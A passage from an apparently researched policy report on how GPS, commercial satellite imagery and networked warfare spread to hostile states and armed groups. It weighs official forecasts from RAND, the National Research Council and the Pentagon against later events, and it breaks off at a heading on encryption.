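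The committee also doubted that degrading the civilian signal would prevent the worst attacks. It wrote that an accuracy of 100 metres was more than adequate for delivering chemical, biological or explosive weapons "if creating terror in a city is the enemy's objective". It recommended that American forces jam the civilian signal where they were fighting, which would also defeat differential correction.

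Pace and colleagues reached a similar view of the degradation by calculating how satellite navigation would affect the accuracy of particular weapons. They began with the Scud, the Soviet-designed ballistic missile that Iraq had fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia. They calculated its total error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so the largest errors dominate. At a range of 300 kilometres, re-entry through the atmosphere contributed 440 metres of error in distance and imprecise engine cut-off contributed 400, and satellite navigation corrects neither. Even if it removed every smaller error that built up before and during the boost, the total error in distance would fall only from about 640 metres to 600. Sideways errors would shrink more, and the missile's CEP would improve by about 20 percent, from 730 metres to just under 600, with almost no difference between the degraded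 and undegraded signals.

Cruise missiles, which fly like aircraft, were the greater worry. They traditionally relied on inertial navigation, in which instruments measure every turn and acceleration and a computer adds them up. Small errors accumulate, so within about two minutes the best inertial system that a poor country could easily buy would be less accurate than even a degraded GPS receiver, whose errors do not grow with time. Pace and colleagues at RAND concluded that the degraded signal was already good enough for attacks on ports, warehouses and airfields, though not for hitting small, hardened buildings or most moving targets. America's allies were more exposed than the United States, especially in the first days of a war. But Pace and colleagues also called GPS "a facilitator, not a driver" of missile proliferation, and judged the threat at the time minor.

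RAND gave small groups much less attention than poor states, which were the subject of all its detailed calculations. It excluded attacks on the continental United States from the cruise missile analysis, partly because terrorism was "an ever-present danger" to which such missiles would add only marginally. Yet in its summary chart, the threat from hostile use ranged from none for the survival of the United States to significant for American lives and property, and the chart listed terrorists and special operations under the latter. RAND had therefore recognized that terrorists would have access to the signal, but it did little to work out how they might use it.

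### The decision to stop

RAND recommended that the president issue a national policy on GPS, keep selective availability (the deliberate degradation of the civilian signal), and consider ending it once the Pentagon had shown that it could deny the signal to an enemy by other means. President Clinton's policy of March 1996 was similar. He promised continuous civilian service worldwide, ordered the Pentagon to develop measures against hostile use, and promised to review selective availability every year from 2000, aiming to end it within a decade.

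Clinton ended the degradation of civilian GPS signals at the first opportunity. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), issued on 1 May, said that from midnight civilians would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately. He presented this as a service to civil and commercial users and said that the secretary of defense had recommended it. The timing also had a military reason. According to Nextgov's *Clinton lifts GPS blinders* (2000), the Pentagon had by then sufficiently proved that it could deny the signal to adversaries.

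The economic case had grown with the civilian market, which had expanded faster than anyone had predicted, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* (1996). The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) counted more than 4 million users and expected the market to double in three years, from $8 billion to over $16 billion. There was also a diplomatic case. The National Research Council and a partner academy had told Congress that degrading the signal sustained foreign doubts about relying on GPS, the journalist Ramon Lopez reported in 1995.

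In 2007 the U.S. government decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without Selective Availability. *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, says that the United States has no intention of ever using the feature again.

### What followed

By 2023 about 5.6 billion satellite navigation devices were in use worldwide, most of them in phones, according to the European Union's space agency. Armed groups benefited in the same way as hikers and delivery drivers. In November 2008, ten gunmen used handheld GPS sets to navigate by sea from Pakistan to Mumbai, where they killed 166 people with rifles, grenades and home-made bombs.

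Groups with a state sponsor acquired satellite-guided weapons. The guidance kits that Israel accuses Iran of supplying to Hezbollah combine inertial instruments with satellite navigation. In January 2022 the Houthis attacked Abu Dhabi, more than 1,000 kilometres away, with missiles and drones that hit a fuel depot and the airport and killed three people. RAND had expected attacks on large, fixed targets like these in allied countries, but had imagined a government firing the missiles. Groups without a sponsor have mainly used satellite navigation in small drones built from commercial parts.

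Defenders have relied on jamming, as the National Research Council recommended. A GPS signal reaches the ground with about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, so it is easy to drown out. Pace and colleagues cited tests in which a one-watt jammer disabled a commercial receiver 22 kilometres away, a range that could cover about 1,500 square kilometres of open ground. The alternative is spoofing, which uses false satellite signals to make a receiver calculate the wrong position. The RAND team thought spoofing would work poorly against a receiver that had already locked on to the real satellites. That was too optimistic about civilian receivers, which operators in several countries now routinely spoof.

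In Ukraine, jamming has made American weapons less effective. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell was 70 percent effective when Ukraine first used it and only 6 percent effective six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted. Ukraine also jams Russian drones. On the night of 8 to 9 July 2025, its air force counted 728 incoming attack drones and decoys. It reported shooting down 296 and listed another 415 as jammed or lost from radar. The 415 overstates what jamming achieved, because it includes decoys that were never going to hit anything. Russia has responded with antennas that ignore signals arriving from a jammer's direction. Such an antenna can block only a limited number of jammers at once, as RAND noted in 1995, and Russian engineers have increased the number of elements from four to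 sixteen to raise that limit.

Jamming also disrupts civilian aircraft and ships outside the battlefield. Russian interference affected nearly 123,000 flights over the Baltic region in the first four months of 2025. Sweden's transport agency had received 733 reports of interference by late August 2025, up from 55 in all of 2023. In October 2025 the assembly of the UN's civil aviation organisation condemned Russia for the interference. In the Middle East, interference disrupted about 1,000 ships a day during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Two tankers collided near the Strait of Hormuz during that war, but the United Arab Emirates blamed the crew's misjudgement, so jamming may not have caused the accident. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, the maritime analysis firm Windward counted more than 1,100 ships with disrupted navigation in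 the Gulf area within a day.

Individuals can also jam satellite navigation signals. In 2013, American regulators sought to fine a truck driver almost $32,000 after he plugged a small illegal jammer into his vehicle and interfered with a new landing system at Newark airport. He was apparently trying to hide his movements from his employer.

### Judging the forecasts

Satellite navigation worked, and the main early mistake was to underestimate its cheap civilian version. Engineers expected the civilian code to perform worse than it did, and almost nobody foresaw how large the civilian market would become. RAND warned that American forces would become more vulnerable to jamming as they came to depend on GPS, and that many small jammers would be harder to counter than a few big ones. Those warnings have held up well.

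The Pentagon overestimated how long it could keep accurate positioning to itself. Its officials were still defending the degradation of the civilian signal while companies were already selling corrections that gave better accuracy than the military signal. The two outside studies did not make this mistake. Pace and colleagues wrote that the United States could not count on keeping its monopoly forever, and attributed its advantage to the training and organisation of its forces.

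The forecasts were less accurate about other states. They predicted that a rival to GPS was unlikely as long as the United States kept its signal free and reliable. The United States did so, but Russia restored its own constellation, the European Union built Galileo, and China completed BeiDou in 2020, because each wanted a system that the American military did not control. An ordinary phone now receives signals from all four systems, so turning off or degrading GPS alone would do little to deny an enemy satellite navigation. RAND also predicted in a footnote that developing nations were unlikely to succeed in fitting satellite receivers to bombs, but Turkey and Pakistan have since done so.

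The RAND and National Research Council studies correctly predicted that small groups would have access to satellite navigation, but they were vague about how those groups would use it. Neither worked out how a militia would come to fire satellite-guided missiles at a foreign capital. Both had told the government that hostile users would have accurate positions whatever it did, that degrading the civilian GPS signal added little safety, and that local jamming would be a better defence. When Clinton's government ended the degradation in 2000, it accepted the spread of accurate positioning for the sake of its benefits, so the spread was a foreseen harm rather than a forecasting error. Some AI companies, which reserve their most capable models for vetted users, now face a similar choice about access.

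Jamming has done more harm than the National Research Council's advice implied. The council had in mind American forces jamming an enemy in wartime, but in the Baltic the people who lose the signal are mostly airline crews and sailors from countries that are not at war.

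## Commercial satellite imagery

Satellite navigation lets a missile work out its own position, but whoever fires it must also know where the target is. A satellite picture tied to a map gives the coordinates of any building on earth. For most of the Cold War only the United States and the Soviet Union had detailed satellite pictures, but today anyone with a phone can view them for free.

### What a picture shows

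The military value of a satellite picture depends largely on its resolution and on the satellite's revisit time. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At a resolution of one metre, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about eight pixels. Revisit time is how long a buyer must wait before a satellite can photograph the same place again.

| Resolution | Pixels covering the car | What a viewer can make out |
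|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | less than a tenth of one | streets, large buildings, ships at a dock |
| 1 metre | about 8 | a car from a bus, but perhaps not from a pickup truck |
| 30 centimetres | about 90 | a car from a pickup truck, types of aircraft, holes in a roof |

What a viewer can identify in a satellite image depends on context as well as resolution. *Commercial Newsgathering From Space* (1987), an Office of Technology Assessment study for a House of Representatives committee, gives these examples. At 10-metre resolution, two articulated lorries parked side by side look the same as a building of that size. But a viewer can often see a bridge narrower than a single 30-metre pixel because it stands out against the water, while the Great Wall of China is hard to find because it is nearly the colour of the land around it.

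A camera with a fixed number of pixels can capture finer detail only by covering a narrower area. France's SPOT satellite, launched in 1986, used 6,000 pixels to photograph a strip 60 kilometres wide at 10-metre resolution. If its designers had spread the same pixels over 20 kilometres, the resolution would have been 3.3 metres, but it would have needed three times as many passes to cover the earth. Even as built, the satellite could photograph a given place on only 7 days out of 26.

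Launching more satellites shortens the time between pictures of the same place. Planet Labs, a Californian company, has more than 200 and photographs most of the earth's land every day at a resolution of about 3 metres. Its larger American rival Vantor, formerly part of Maxar, sells 30-centimetre pictures of places its customers choose. The Middle East Forum, an American think tank, argues that the two kinds of service together have ended strategic surprise for large offensives. They are much less useful for tracking moving targets than for watching fixed sites such as runways. A merchant ship at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres between daily pictures.

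### Whom the forecasters feared

The Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy wrote in 1988 that the United States must stop an enemy from "using space freely to support his targeting of our forces". Its members were thinking of the Soviet Union, whose military use of space they called particularly ominous. They proposed controlling space in wartime, which does not help much against an enemy who buys satellite images from a company in a friendly country.

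Eight months earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had examined a different user, the press. Television networks had begun to show satellite pictures of the Chernobyl reactor and a Soviet launch site, and some journalists wanted a satellite of their own. At a workshop, security experts feared that the press might reveal American military operations, provoke foreign governments into retaliating against the United States, or give intelligence to countries without spy satellites. They also feared that it might rush leaders into decisions during a crisis, or start a crisis by misreading a picture. Terrorism came up only as a way for a hostile government to take revenge for an embarrassing disclosure.

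The study's economics were sound. A press satellite with 5-metre resolution would cost $215 million to $470 million to set up, or $35,000 to $73,000 for each story, about ten times what networks were spending on daily news coverage. No news organisation built one. The staff also warned that many nations would have imaging satellites within a decade, so American news agencies could buy abroad whatever Washington withheld at home. They thought the press would have a weaker constitutional claim against the government if it simply asked an imaging company to stop distributing pictures during a crisis and the company agreed.

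By 1988 the Soviet Union was selling 5-metre pictures on the open market, and American companies wanted to compete. President Clinton allowed them to in March 1994 with a directive, *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994). Under it, the government would normally license any company whose pictures were no better than those on sale, or planned for sale, elsewhere. In a covering memo, Samuel Berger, the deputy national security adviser, told Clinton that the American lead was "eroding" as more countries acquired satellites, and passed on an estimate that the industry could be worth $5 billion to $15 billion by the turn of the century.

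The licence required a company to keep a year's record of what it had directed its satellites to photograph, and to transmit its data in a format the government could use. The most important condition, which became known as shutter control, let the commerce secretary order the company to limit what it photographed or sold if the secretary of defense or the secretary of state found that national security, international obligations or foreign policy might be at risk. The classified text also required that the United States be able to cut off an adversary's access to data from any militarily useful satellite that it let a company export. The White House's public fact sheet, *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, omitted this requirement.

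Both the secret and public versions focus on foreign states. Neither mentions terrorists, although some defence and intelligence officials worried in those years that terrorists might buy Russian satellite images.

RAND's researchers paid more attention to the benefits. In *Commercial Observation Satellites*, Baker, O'Connell and Williamson (2001) expected the new satellites to offer timely overhead pictures to "almost anyone", which is about as clear a forecast of diffusion to individuals as the official literature contains. They called the effects on world affairs highly uncertain but thought greater transparency would do good on balance. A companion study by O'Connell, Baker and colleagues (2001), *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Industry*, dealt with the risks to the companies, including a slow and unpredictable licensing process. Outside government, the Carnegie Endowment (1999)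 had already observed that the pictures would affect the balance of power between state and nonstate actors.

After the attacks of September 2001, federal agencies took maps and data off the internet, and the government's mapping agency sponsored a RAND study of whether this made anyone safer from terrorists. RAND's researchers examined more than 2,000 web pages and found more than 300 other sources of similar information, according to *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004). They concluded that public information could help an attacker choose and locate a target, but that planning a strike would probably require more reliable, detailed and recent information. They did not rule out that attackers could exploit the public information.

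### Free pictures and armed groups

In June 2005, fifteen months after that study, Google released Google Earth, a free program that joined satellite and aerial photographs into a globe. Google had bought the company that developed it, whose investors included the CIA's venture fund. Most of the pictures were months or years old, but a user could read the coordinates of anything under the cursor.

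India's president, the missile engineer A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, warned early, in October 2005, that commercial satellite pictures could help terrorists. In January 2007 British soldiers raiding houses in Basra, in southern Iraq, found printed Google Earth pictures of their own bases. According to the Daily Telegraph, these showed tents, latrines and parking areas for lightly armoured vehicles, and somebody had written the coordinates of one camp on the back. Later that year a commander of the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades in Gaza told the Guardian that his group used Google Earth to choose targets for its rockets.

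The military effect was probably small. The rockets from Gaza were unguided and often missed by hundreds of metres, so exact coordinates added little. In Basra, the images mainly spared someone the risk of measuring a perimeter on foot. The 2008 Mumbai attack supported RAND's belief that attackers would want more recent information, since its planners used Google Earth but also sent a man to film their targets.

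Recent images are more useful, and armed groups with powerful allies have apparently obtained them. In January 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company, Spacety, which it accused of supplying radar images of Ukraine to support the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. In April 2025 the State Department accused another Chinese company, Chang Guang, of directly supporting Houthi attacks on American interests. Both companies denied the accusations. The US government has its own reasons to blame Chinese firms, but its accusations fit a 1987 forecast by the Office of Technology Assessment, which expected foreign suppliers to cause American controls to fail.

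Nonstate actors have also acquired satellite imagery on behalf of a state. In August 2022 a Ukrainian charity run by the television presenter Serhiy Prytula used about $16 million that the public had donated for drones to buy Ukraine's military the use of a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE. A radar satellite records the echoes of its own radio pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. No official forecaster of the 1980s or 1990s seems to have imagined a charity paying for a reconnaissance satellite during a war.

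### Investigators without a security clearance

Journalists, researchers and amateurs have probably made the most effective use of commercial satellite images. In open-source investigation, they work out what happened from material that anyone can obtain. An investigator may start with a phone video of an explosion and compare its skyline, road layout and buildings with satellite images until only one place fits. The direction of the shadows in the video then gives an approximate time of day. Satellite images from before and after the event narrow down the date and show what changed on the ground.

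Bellingcat, a group founded by the British blogger Eliot Higgins in 2014, made the method famous. After a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine that July, Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers on the day of the attack. Bellingcat compared the vegetation and vehicle tracks with those in commercial pictures and concluded that the Russian pictures had been taken weeks earlier. In April 2022, when Russia denied killing civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, The New York Times used pictures from Maxar to show that bodies had been lying in a street while Russian troops still held the town. Commercial pictures had also provided the first public evidence of Russia's build-up before the invasion.

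Democracies have also had to answer for what satellite images show. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 175 people. Storybench's *Behind the Scenes OSI* reports that several news organisations and Bellingcat used satellite images to investigate. An American military inquiry has since found the United States responsible, according to press accounts cited in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) recounts that, two days after the Minab strike, CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait before the Pentagon had given details of the Iranian drone attack that killed six Americans there.

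The Kuwait picture also shows why armies object. The American public learned of a loss from it, and Iran could also have used it to judge how accurately its drone had struck.

### Turning the cameras off

Washington has generally preferred to buy imagery or make requests of companies rather than use shutter control. When it began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the mapping agency paid about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos. This American satellite had brought 1-metre resolution to the commercial market two years earlier. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the company had proposed such an arrangement that August, and the agency saw that it would provide every picture the satellite could take and reduce the risk to American operations. The deal also avoided a lawsuit, because broadcasters had promised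 to challenge shutter control in court the first time the government used it, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*.

In the 1990s, Congress barred American companies from selling pictures of Israel sharper than those available from foreign suppliers. Regulators set the limit at 2 metres and lowered it to 40 centimetres in 2020, after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already sold sharper pictures than the old limit allowed, according to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack.

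In March 2025 the United States used a friendly state's dependence on American satellite imagery against it. While pressing Ukraine to negotiate, the Trump administration suspended Ukrainian users' access for several days to Maxar images supplied through a US government service.

The limits during the 2026 war with Iran have been much wider. Planet first delayed its pictures of the region by 96 hours, then extended the delay to two weeks on 10 March. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that both Planet and Vantor denied that month that they were acting on government orders. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that on 4 April Planet told customers the government had asked all providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely. Compliance was voluntary, and Planet applied the request to pictures going back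 to 9 March. Vantor kept its own restrictions, which it attributed to company policy.

Planet restored its Middle East service in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but limits were in force again by November. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that they covered Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as the Gulf. Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026) reported that the European Union also agreed in July to an American request to delay its free Copernicus pictures of the Gulf by 24 hours. The sharpest Copernicus pictures show 10 metres of ground per pixel, no more detail than the French satellite offered in 1986.

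A delay of two weeks should stop an enemy from using a company's pictures to attack parked aircraft or ships in port, which will usually have moved by then. It does little to protect barracks, fuel tanks and runways. No public evidence shows how many attacks, if any, the limits prevented. SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported that Iran also had Russian satellite pictures, which helped it target American bases. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that Kevin O'Connell, who worked on both of RAND's 2001 studies and later ran the Commerce Department's space office, has pointed out that China could easily provide pictures of the same areas.

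The harm to other users is easier to see. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times opinion video on the effects. Researchers who map destruction in Gaza can no longer readily identify the kind of building hit or the weapon used, and aid groups have more difficulty judging what displaced people need. Earlier pictures had revealed more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted, so critics have grounds to suspect that the restrictions were partly meant to avoid embarrassment. The companies say they are also protecting allied troops, which may explain why the restrictions cover Gaza and Lebanon, where Israeli forces have fought. But case-by-case limits on sensitive sites would have served that purpose with less harm to investigators. *Eyes Wide Open*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research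 centre, had recommended that the government keep sales open and consider controls for specific locations.

The government has this influence because it is the companies' main customer. Before the war, Witjes and Olbrich had questioned the optimistic story of global transparency in *A fragile transparency*, and the 2026 limits support their doubts. Investigators kept working during the blackout, but without one of their best sources. In late 2026 the House Intelligence Committee asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

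### What governments keep

States still have the sharpest cameras, partly for reasons of physics. The smallest detail a telescope can separate is roughly

d = 1.22 λh / D

where λ is the wavelength of light, h the satellite's height and D the width of its mirror. Vantor's WorldView-3 has a mirror of 1.1 metres and orbits at 617 kilometres, so in green light, with a wavelength of half a millionth of a metre, the limit is about 34 centimetres. Analysts believe that American spy satellites have mirrors about 2.4 metres wide and can pass as low as 300 kilometres, which would bring the limit below 8 centimetres. In August 2019 President Trump published a picture of a damaged Iranian launch pad that outside experts judged to have a resolution of about 10 centimetres. At that resolution the car in the table covers roughly 800 pixels, nine times as many as in the best ordinary commercial picture.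 The gap may narrow, since an American company, Albedo, launched a low-flying satellite in 2025 with the aim of selling 10-centimetre pictures.

Governments also control what their satellites photograph and when. An intelligence agency can point its own satellite at a suspected missile launcher, check the picture against intercepted radio traffic and pass the location to a waiting aircraft. A private buyer has to place an order, which may wait behind a government's, and then find someone who can interpret the image. A delay of a day or two hardly matters for watching a port or proving that a school was hit, but it usually rules out hitting a launcher that drives away within minutes.

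## Networked forces and the internet

Getting a launcher's location from a satellite to an aircraft before the launcher moves requires a network. In the late 1990s a group of American officers and officials built a theory of war around such networks. They expected forces that shared information to beat those that did not, often so badly that the enemy would give up. Their plans relied heavily on commercial technology that the public was also buying to get on the internet.

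### From shared sensors to combat power

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a civilian adviser to the Joint Staff, gave the theory its best-known statement in the January 1998 issue of Proceedings, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. They called it network-centric warfare. Their argument had five steps:

1. Radars, aircraft, satellites and troops send what they detect to one another as well as to their own headquarters.
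2. Computers combine the reports into a common picture, so every unit sees the same friendly and enemy positions.
3. Commanders decide faster, because they no longer wait for reports to climb the chain of command. Small units that know the commander's aim can coordinate on their own initiative, which Cebrowski and Garstka called self-synchronization.
4. The best-placed weapon fires at a target, whoever found it. The same number of ships, aircraft and soldiers therefore has more effect.
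5. Rapid early blows close off the enemy's options until resistance looks pointless. This is "lock-out", a term from business, where one product, such as the VHS videotape, can drive a rival from the market.

Sharing radar data can by itself give a ship much more warning of a missile attack. A ship's radar cannot detect targets beyond the horizon, which lies about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres away, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only within 28 kilometres, which the missile covers in less than two minutes at 900 kilometres an hour. An aircraft at 8,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 375 kilometres, farther than most anti-ship missiles fly. If the aircraft shares this data, the ship can prepare as soon as the aircraft detects the missile.

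Cebrowski and Garstka based their claim about the benefit of adding units on Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's power grows with the square of its number of members. Ten units have 45 possible links between pairs, and a hundred units have 4,950. Critics have since proposed a slower rate of growth, proportional to n log n, under which going from ten units to a hundred multiplies the network's value by 20 instead of 100. Both rules count connections and assume that the information they carry is worth having. The Brookings critique of the revolution in military affairs challenged this assumption with the computing adage "garbage in, garbage out" and quoted Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, who observed that American forces had possessed "information dominance in Somalia", where they failed.

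David Alberts, Garstka and Frederick Stein developed the theory in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999), published by CCRP, a Pentagon research programme on command and control. They were more cautious than many of their readers, writing that nobody was yet an expert on the subject or knew whether networks would make American forces more or less vulnerable. They also conceded that American collection systems were not designed for peacekeeping and similar operations, though they thought networks would help there too.

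### What the advocates expected of opponents

The Joint Chiefs of Staff published the most official version of these ideas in *Joint Vision 2010* (1996), before the theory had a name. The plan, issued under their chairman, General John Shalikashvili, covered all the American armed services. Its goal was "full spectrum dominance", the ability to dominate any opponent in operations ranging from humanitarian aid to the most intense war. This depended on information superiority, which the chiefs defined as collecting and distributing an uninterrupted flow of information while exploiting or blocking the enemy's. They expected the combined technologies to make American forces about ten times more lethal.

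The chiefs expected opponents to adapt. They wrote that "states or groups" would oppose the United States, and that wider access to advanced technology would increase the number of actors able to upset regional balances of power. Their "most vexing future adversary" would use technology, including information technology, to improve quickly and counter American strengths. They were less certain that technology would help in missions that required troops to occupy cities or jungles. In *Joint Vision 2020* (2000) they added that opponents would have access to much of the same commercial technology as the United States. According to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, they called indirect attacks on American weak points "perhaps the most serious danger the United States faces in the immediate future".

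The chiefs foresaw diffusion, at least in general terms, but wrongly believed that the United States could still deny opponents the use of information. An army can jam a radio or bomb a headquarters, but it cannot stop an insurgent from reading a public website without blocking everyone else too.

Nye and Owens (1996) were more confident that the lead would last. Joseph Nye had just left a senior Pentagon post, and Admiral William Owens had just retired as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In *America's Information Edge*, published in Foreign Affairs, they argued that the country that could best lead the information revolution would be more powerful than any other, and that the American advantage would almost certainly grow over the next decade. They attributed this advantage to Cold War investment and an unmatched ability to integrate complex systems. They treated terrorism as a problem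 that better American information would help to solve, much as the 1988 commissioners had treated insurgency.

Cebrowski and Garstka's lock-out implied that the leader's early advantage would compound, which left little room for an enemy who bought the same equipment and used it differently. Within months, the Marine colonel T. X. Hammes objected in *War Isn't A Rational Business* that an enemy can refuse to compete in the business his opponent has chosen. Palestinian fighters had prevailed against a quicker Israeli army by prolonging the conflict until Israelis lost the political will to continue. The Somalis of Mogadishu had defeated American sensors by blending into the population, and they knew where American troops were based and which routes a rescue force would take. Hammes also wrote that a terrorist, insurgent or gang member could easily track American forces through the internet,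 CNN and commercial satellite photographs, an accurate forecast made seven years before Google Earth.

There was an economic reason to expect the same thing. In the Stanford study *The Information Technologies and Defense*, Goodman (1996) noted that the Pentagon had bought most of the world's advanced electronics in the early 1960s but by the mid-1990s accounted for less than 1 percent of the American market. The Pentagon could no longer set the pace of the technology or decide who got it. The allied export controls that had kept computers from Communist countries ended in 1994.

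### The theory of netwar

By then, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND had reached the opposite conclusion about who would benefit. In 1992 they began writing about two kinds of future conflict. Cyberwar would be fighting between armed forces over information. Netwar would be conflict short of conventional war, in which small groups and individuals coordinated through networks, often without a central command. In *The Advent Of Netwar*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1996) wrote that many terrorists and criminals were already developing the ability to wage netwar.

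In *Networks, Netwars, and the Fight for the Future*, Ronfeldt and Arquilla (2001) concluded that power was "migrating to nonstate actors" and that networks had so far held the advantage. Their central claim was about organisation. In a chain network, messages pass from one member to the next; in a hub, everyone communicates through the centre; and in an "all-channel" network, everyone can reach everyone else. A group of 20 people has 19 links as a chain or a hub and 190 as an all-channel network. Maintaining 190 links was slow and expensive until the internet made it nearly free. They argued that governments would adopt the all-channel form late because their hierarchies held them back, while outlaws had less to unlearn.

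This was an official assessment by the definition used here, since RAND wrote much of it for the Defense Department. The Pentagon office for command, control, communications and intelligence sponsored Arquilla and Ronfeldt's *Networks and Netwars* (2001). Alberts was director of research in that office when he helped write the book on network-centric warfare. The office was therefore funding one theory that information technology would lock opponents out and another that it would strengthen them.

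Arquilla and Ronfeldt correctly predicted that terrorists, criminals and political activists would all be early users of the internet. They also expected more of these groups to aim at disruption than at destruction. But they overstated the advantage of having no centre. Each link that helps a secret group to coordinate also gives the police another way in. In an all-channel network, where every member is linked to every other, one captured member of a group of 20 can expose the other 19. Al-Qaeda's leaders planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 centrally, chose the pilots and paid for their training from a protected base in Afghanistan. Peaceful networks also struggled to keep their gains. Egyptian protesters who organised on Facebook helped to force out President Hosni Mubarak in 18 days in 2011, but the army took power back in 2013.

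### Iraq after 2003

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was the first large test of a networked force. American troops reached central Baghdad in three weeks, and many of their vehicles carried screens that showed where other friendly units were. Writers at the U.S. Army War College later credited network-centric operations with raising awareness enough to defeat the Iraqi forces quickly.

The common picture showed friendly units far better than enemy ones. On the night of 2 April, a battalion of about 1,000 soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone held a bridge over the Euphrates near Baghdad against 5,000 to 10,000 Iraqi soldiers with tanks. Marcone told *Technology Review* in 2004 that he had received no information about them beforehand. His battalion still won, thanks to better tanks, training and air support. Networks contributed to the speed of the invasion, but it is hard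 to separate their effect from the weakness of the Iraqi army after twelve years of sanctions.

The insurgency that followed closely matched the Hammes article. Fighters wore civilian clothes and disappeared after attacking. By June 2007 they were carrying out about 180 attacks a day. About 140 American service members died before President Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May 2003, and more than 4,200 died afterwards. Cebrowski, who by then ran the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, wrote in his foreword to the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* (2005) that recent progress in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere was "most encouraging".

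Insurgent groups filmed their attacks and posted the videos online, often within hours. In May 2004 Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's group beheaded an American businessman, Nicholas Berg, and by one count people downloaded the video about half a million times in a day. In March 2007 Sunni insurgents issued nearly a thousand statements, according to a study for Radio Free Europe. Younes Tsouli, a student in his early twenties who had no military training and had never been to Iraq, distributed films and bomb-making manuals for al-Zarqawi's group from a flat in west London. He once stored dozens of files on a server belonging to the Arkansas highway department.

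Gunderson (2009), in *Network-Centric Warfare (NCW)*, a review from the Naval Postgraduate School, concluded that al-Qaeda had applied network-centric theory better than the Pentagon. Its cells understood their leaders' aims, acted independently and used the public web as their network, while American forces closed their own networks off from it. He credited Cebrowski, Alberts and their colleagues with warning that opponents might be terrorist groups and noting that the inventor of a method of war is often not the one who uses it best.

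His comparison goes too far. Very few Iraqis had internet access in the mid-2000s, so the films reached mainly foreign supporters and television stations. West Point researchers studied captured records of foreign fighters who entered Iraq in 2006 and 2007. Of the fighters who explained how they had been recruited, only about 3 percent mentioned the internet, while most named acquaintances or relatives. By the time he wrote, al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch had also lost most of its ground, largely because Sunni tribes turned against it and the United States sent more troops.

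Networks also helped the Americans. Special operations units under General Stanley McChrystal put analysts from many agencies in the same room and immediately passed them captured phones and documents, so that one raid could supply the target for another the same night. Their raids rose from 18 a month in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006. This was close to what Cebrowski and Garstka had described, and to Arquilla and Ronfeldt's advice that it takes networks to fight networks. The raids severely damaged al-Zarqawi's organisation but did not end the war, because the group could replace its dead and Iraq's political conflict continued.

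### The Islamic State's recruits

The remnants of that organisation became the Islamic State, which captured Mosul in June 2014 and soon ruled a third of Iraq and Syria. In a census of its supporters on Twitter, J. M. Berger and Jonathon Morgan found at least 46,000 active accounts in the last months of 2014. Between a few hundred and 2,000 very active users produced much of the traffic. The group's media offices also made polished films in several languages, and its recruiters answered questions from sympathisers in private messages.

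In 2018, researchers at King's College London counted about 41,000 foreigners from 80 countries who had joined the Islamic State, including nearly 5,000 women and a similar number of children. This was far more than any earlier jihadist movement had attracted. The best estimates for foreign volunteers in Afghanistan in the 1980s, before the web existed, run from 5,000 to 20,000.

The internet explains only part of the difference. Syria was easier to reach than Afghanistan, since a recruit could fly to Turkey and take a bus to the border. The group also offered salaries, housing and a state to live in. Many recruits came in clusters from particular towns, such as Derna in Libya, where friends and relatives had gone first. The Soufan Group, a security consultancy, judged in 2015 that online propaganda more often prepared people to be persuaded than persuaded them on its own.

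Twitter suspended more than 1.2 million accounts for promoting terrorism between August 2015 and the end of 2017, and Islamic State supporters moved to Telegram, a messaging service where fewer outsiders would see their posts. The Islamic State also had a central leadership, with ministries, tax offices and payrolls. Its propaganda output had already shrunk by the time it lost its last territory in March 2019. Individuals it inspired have continued to carry out attacks, including the man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025.

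### The dispute over encryption

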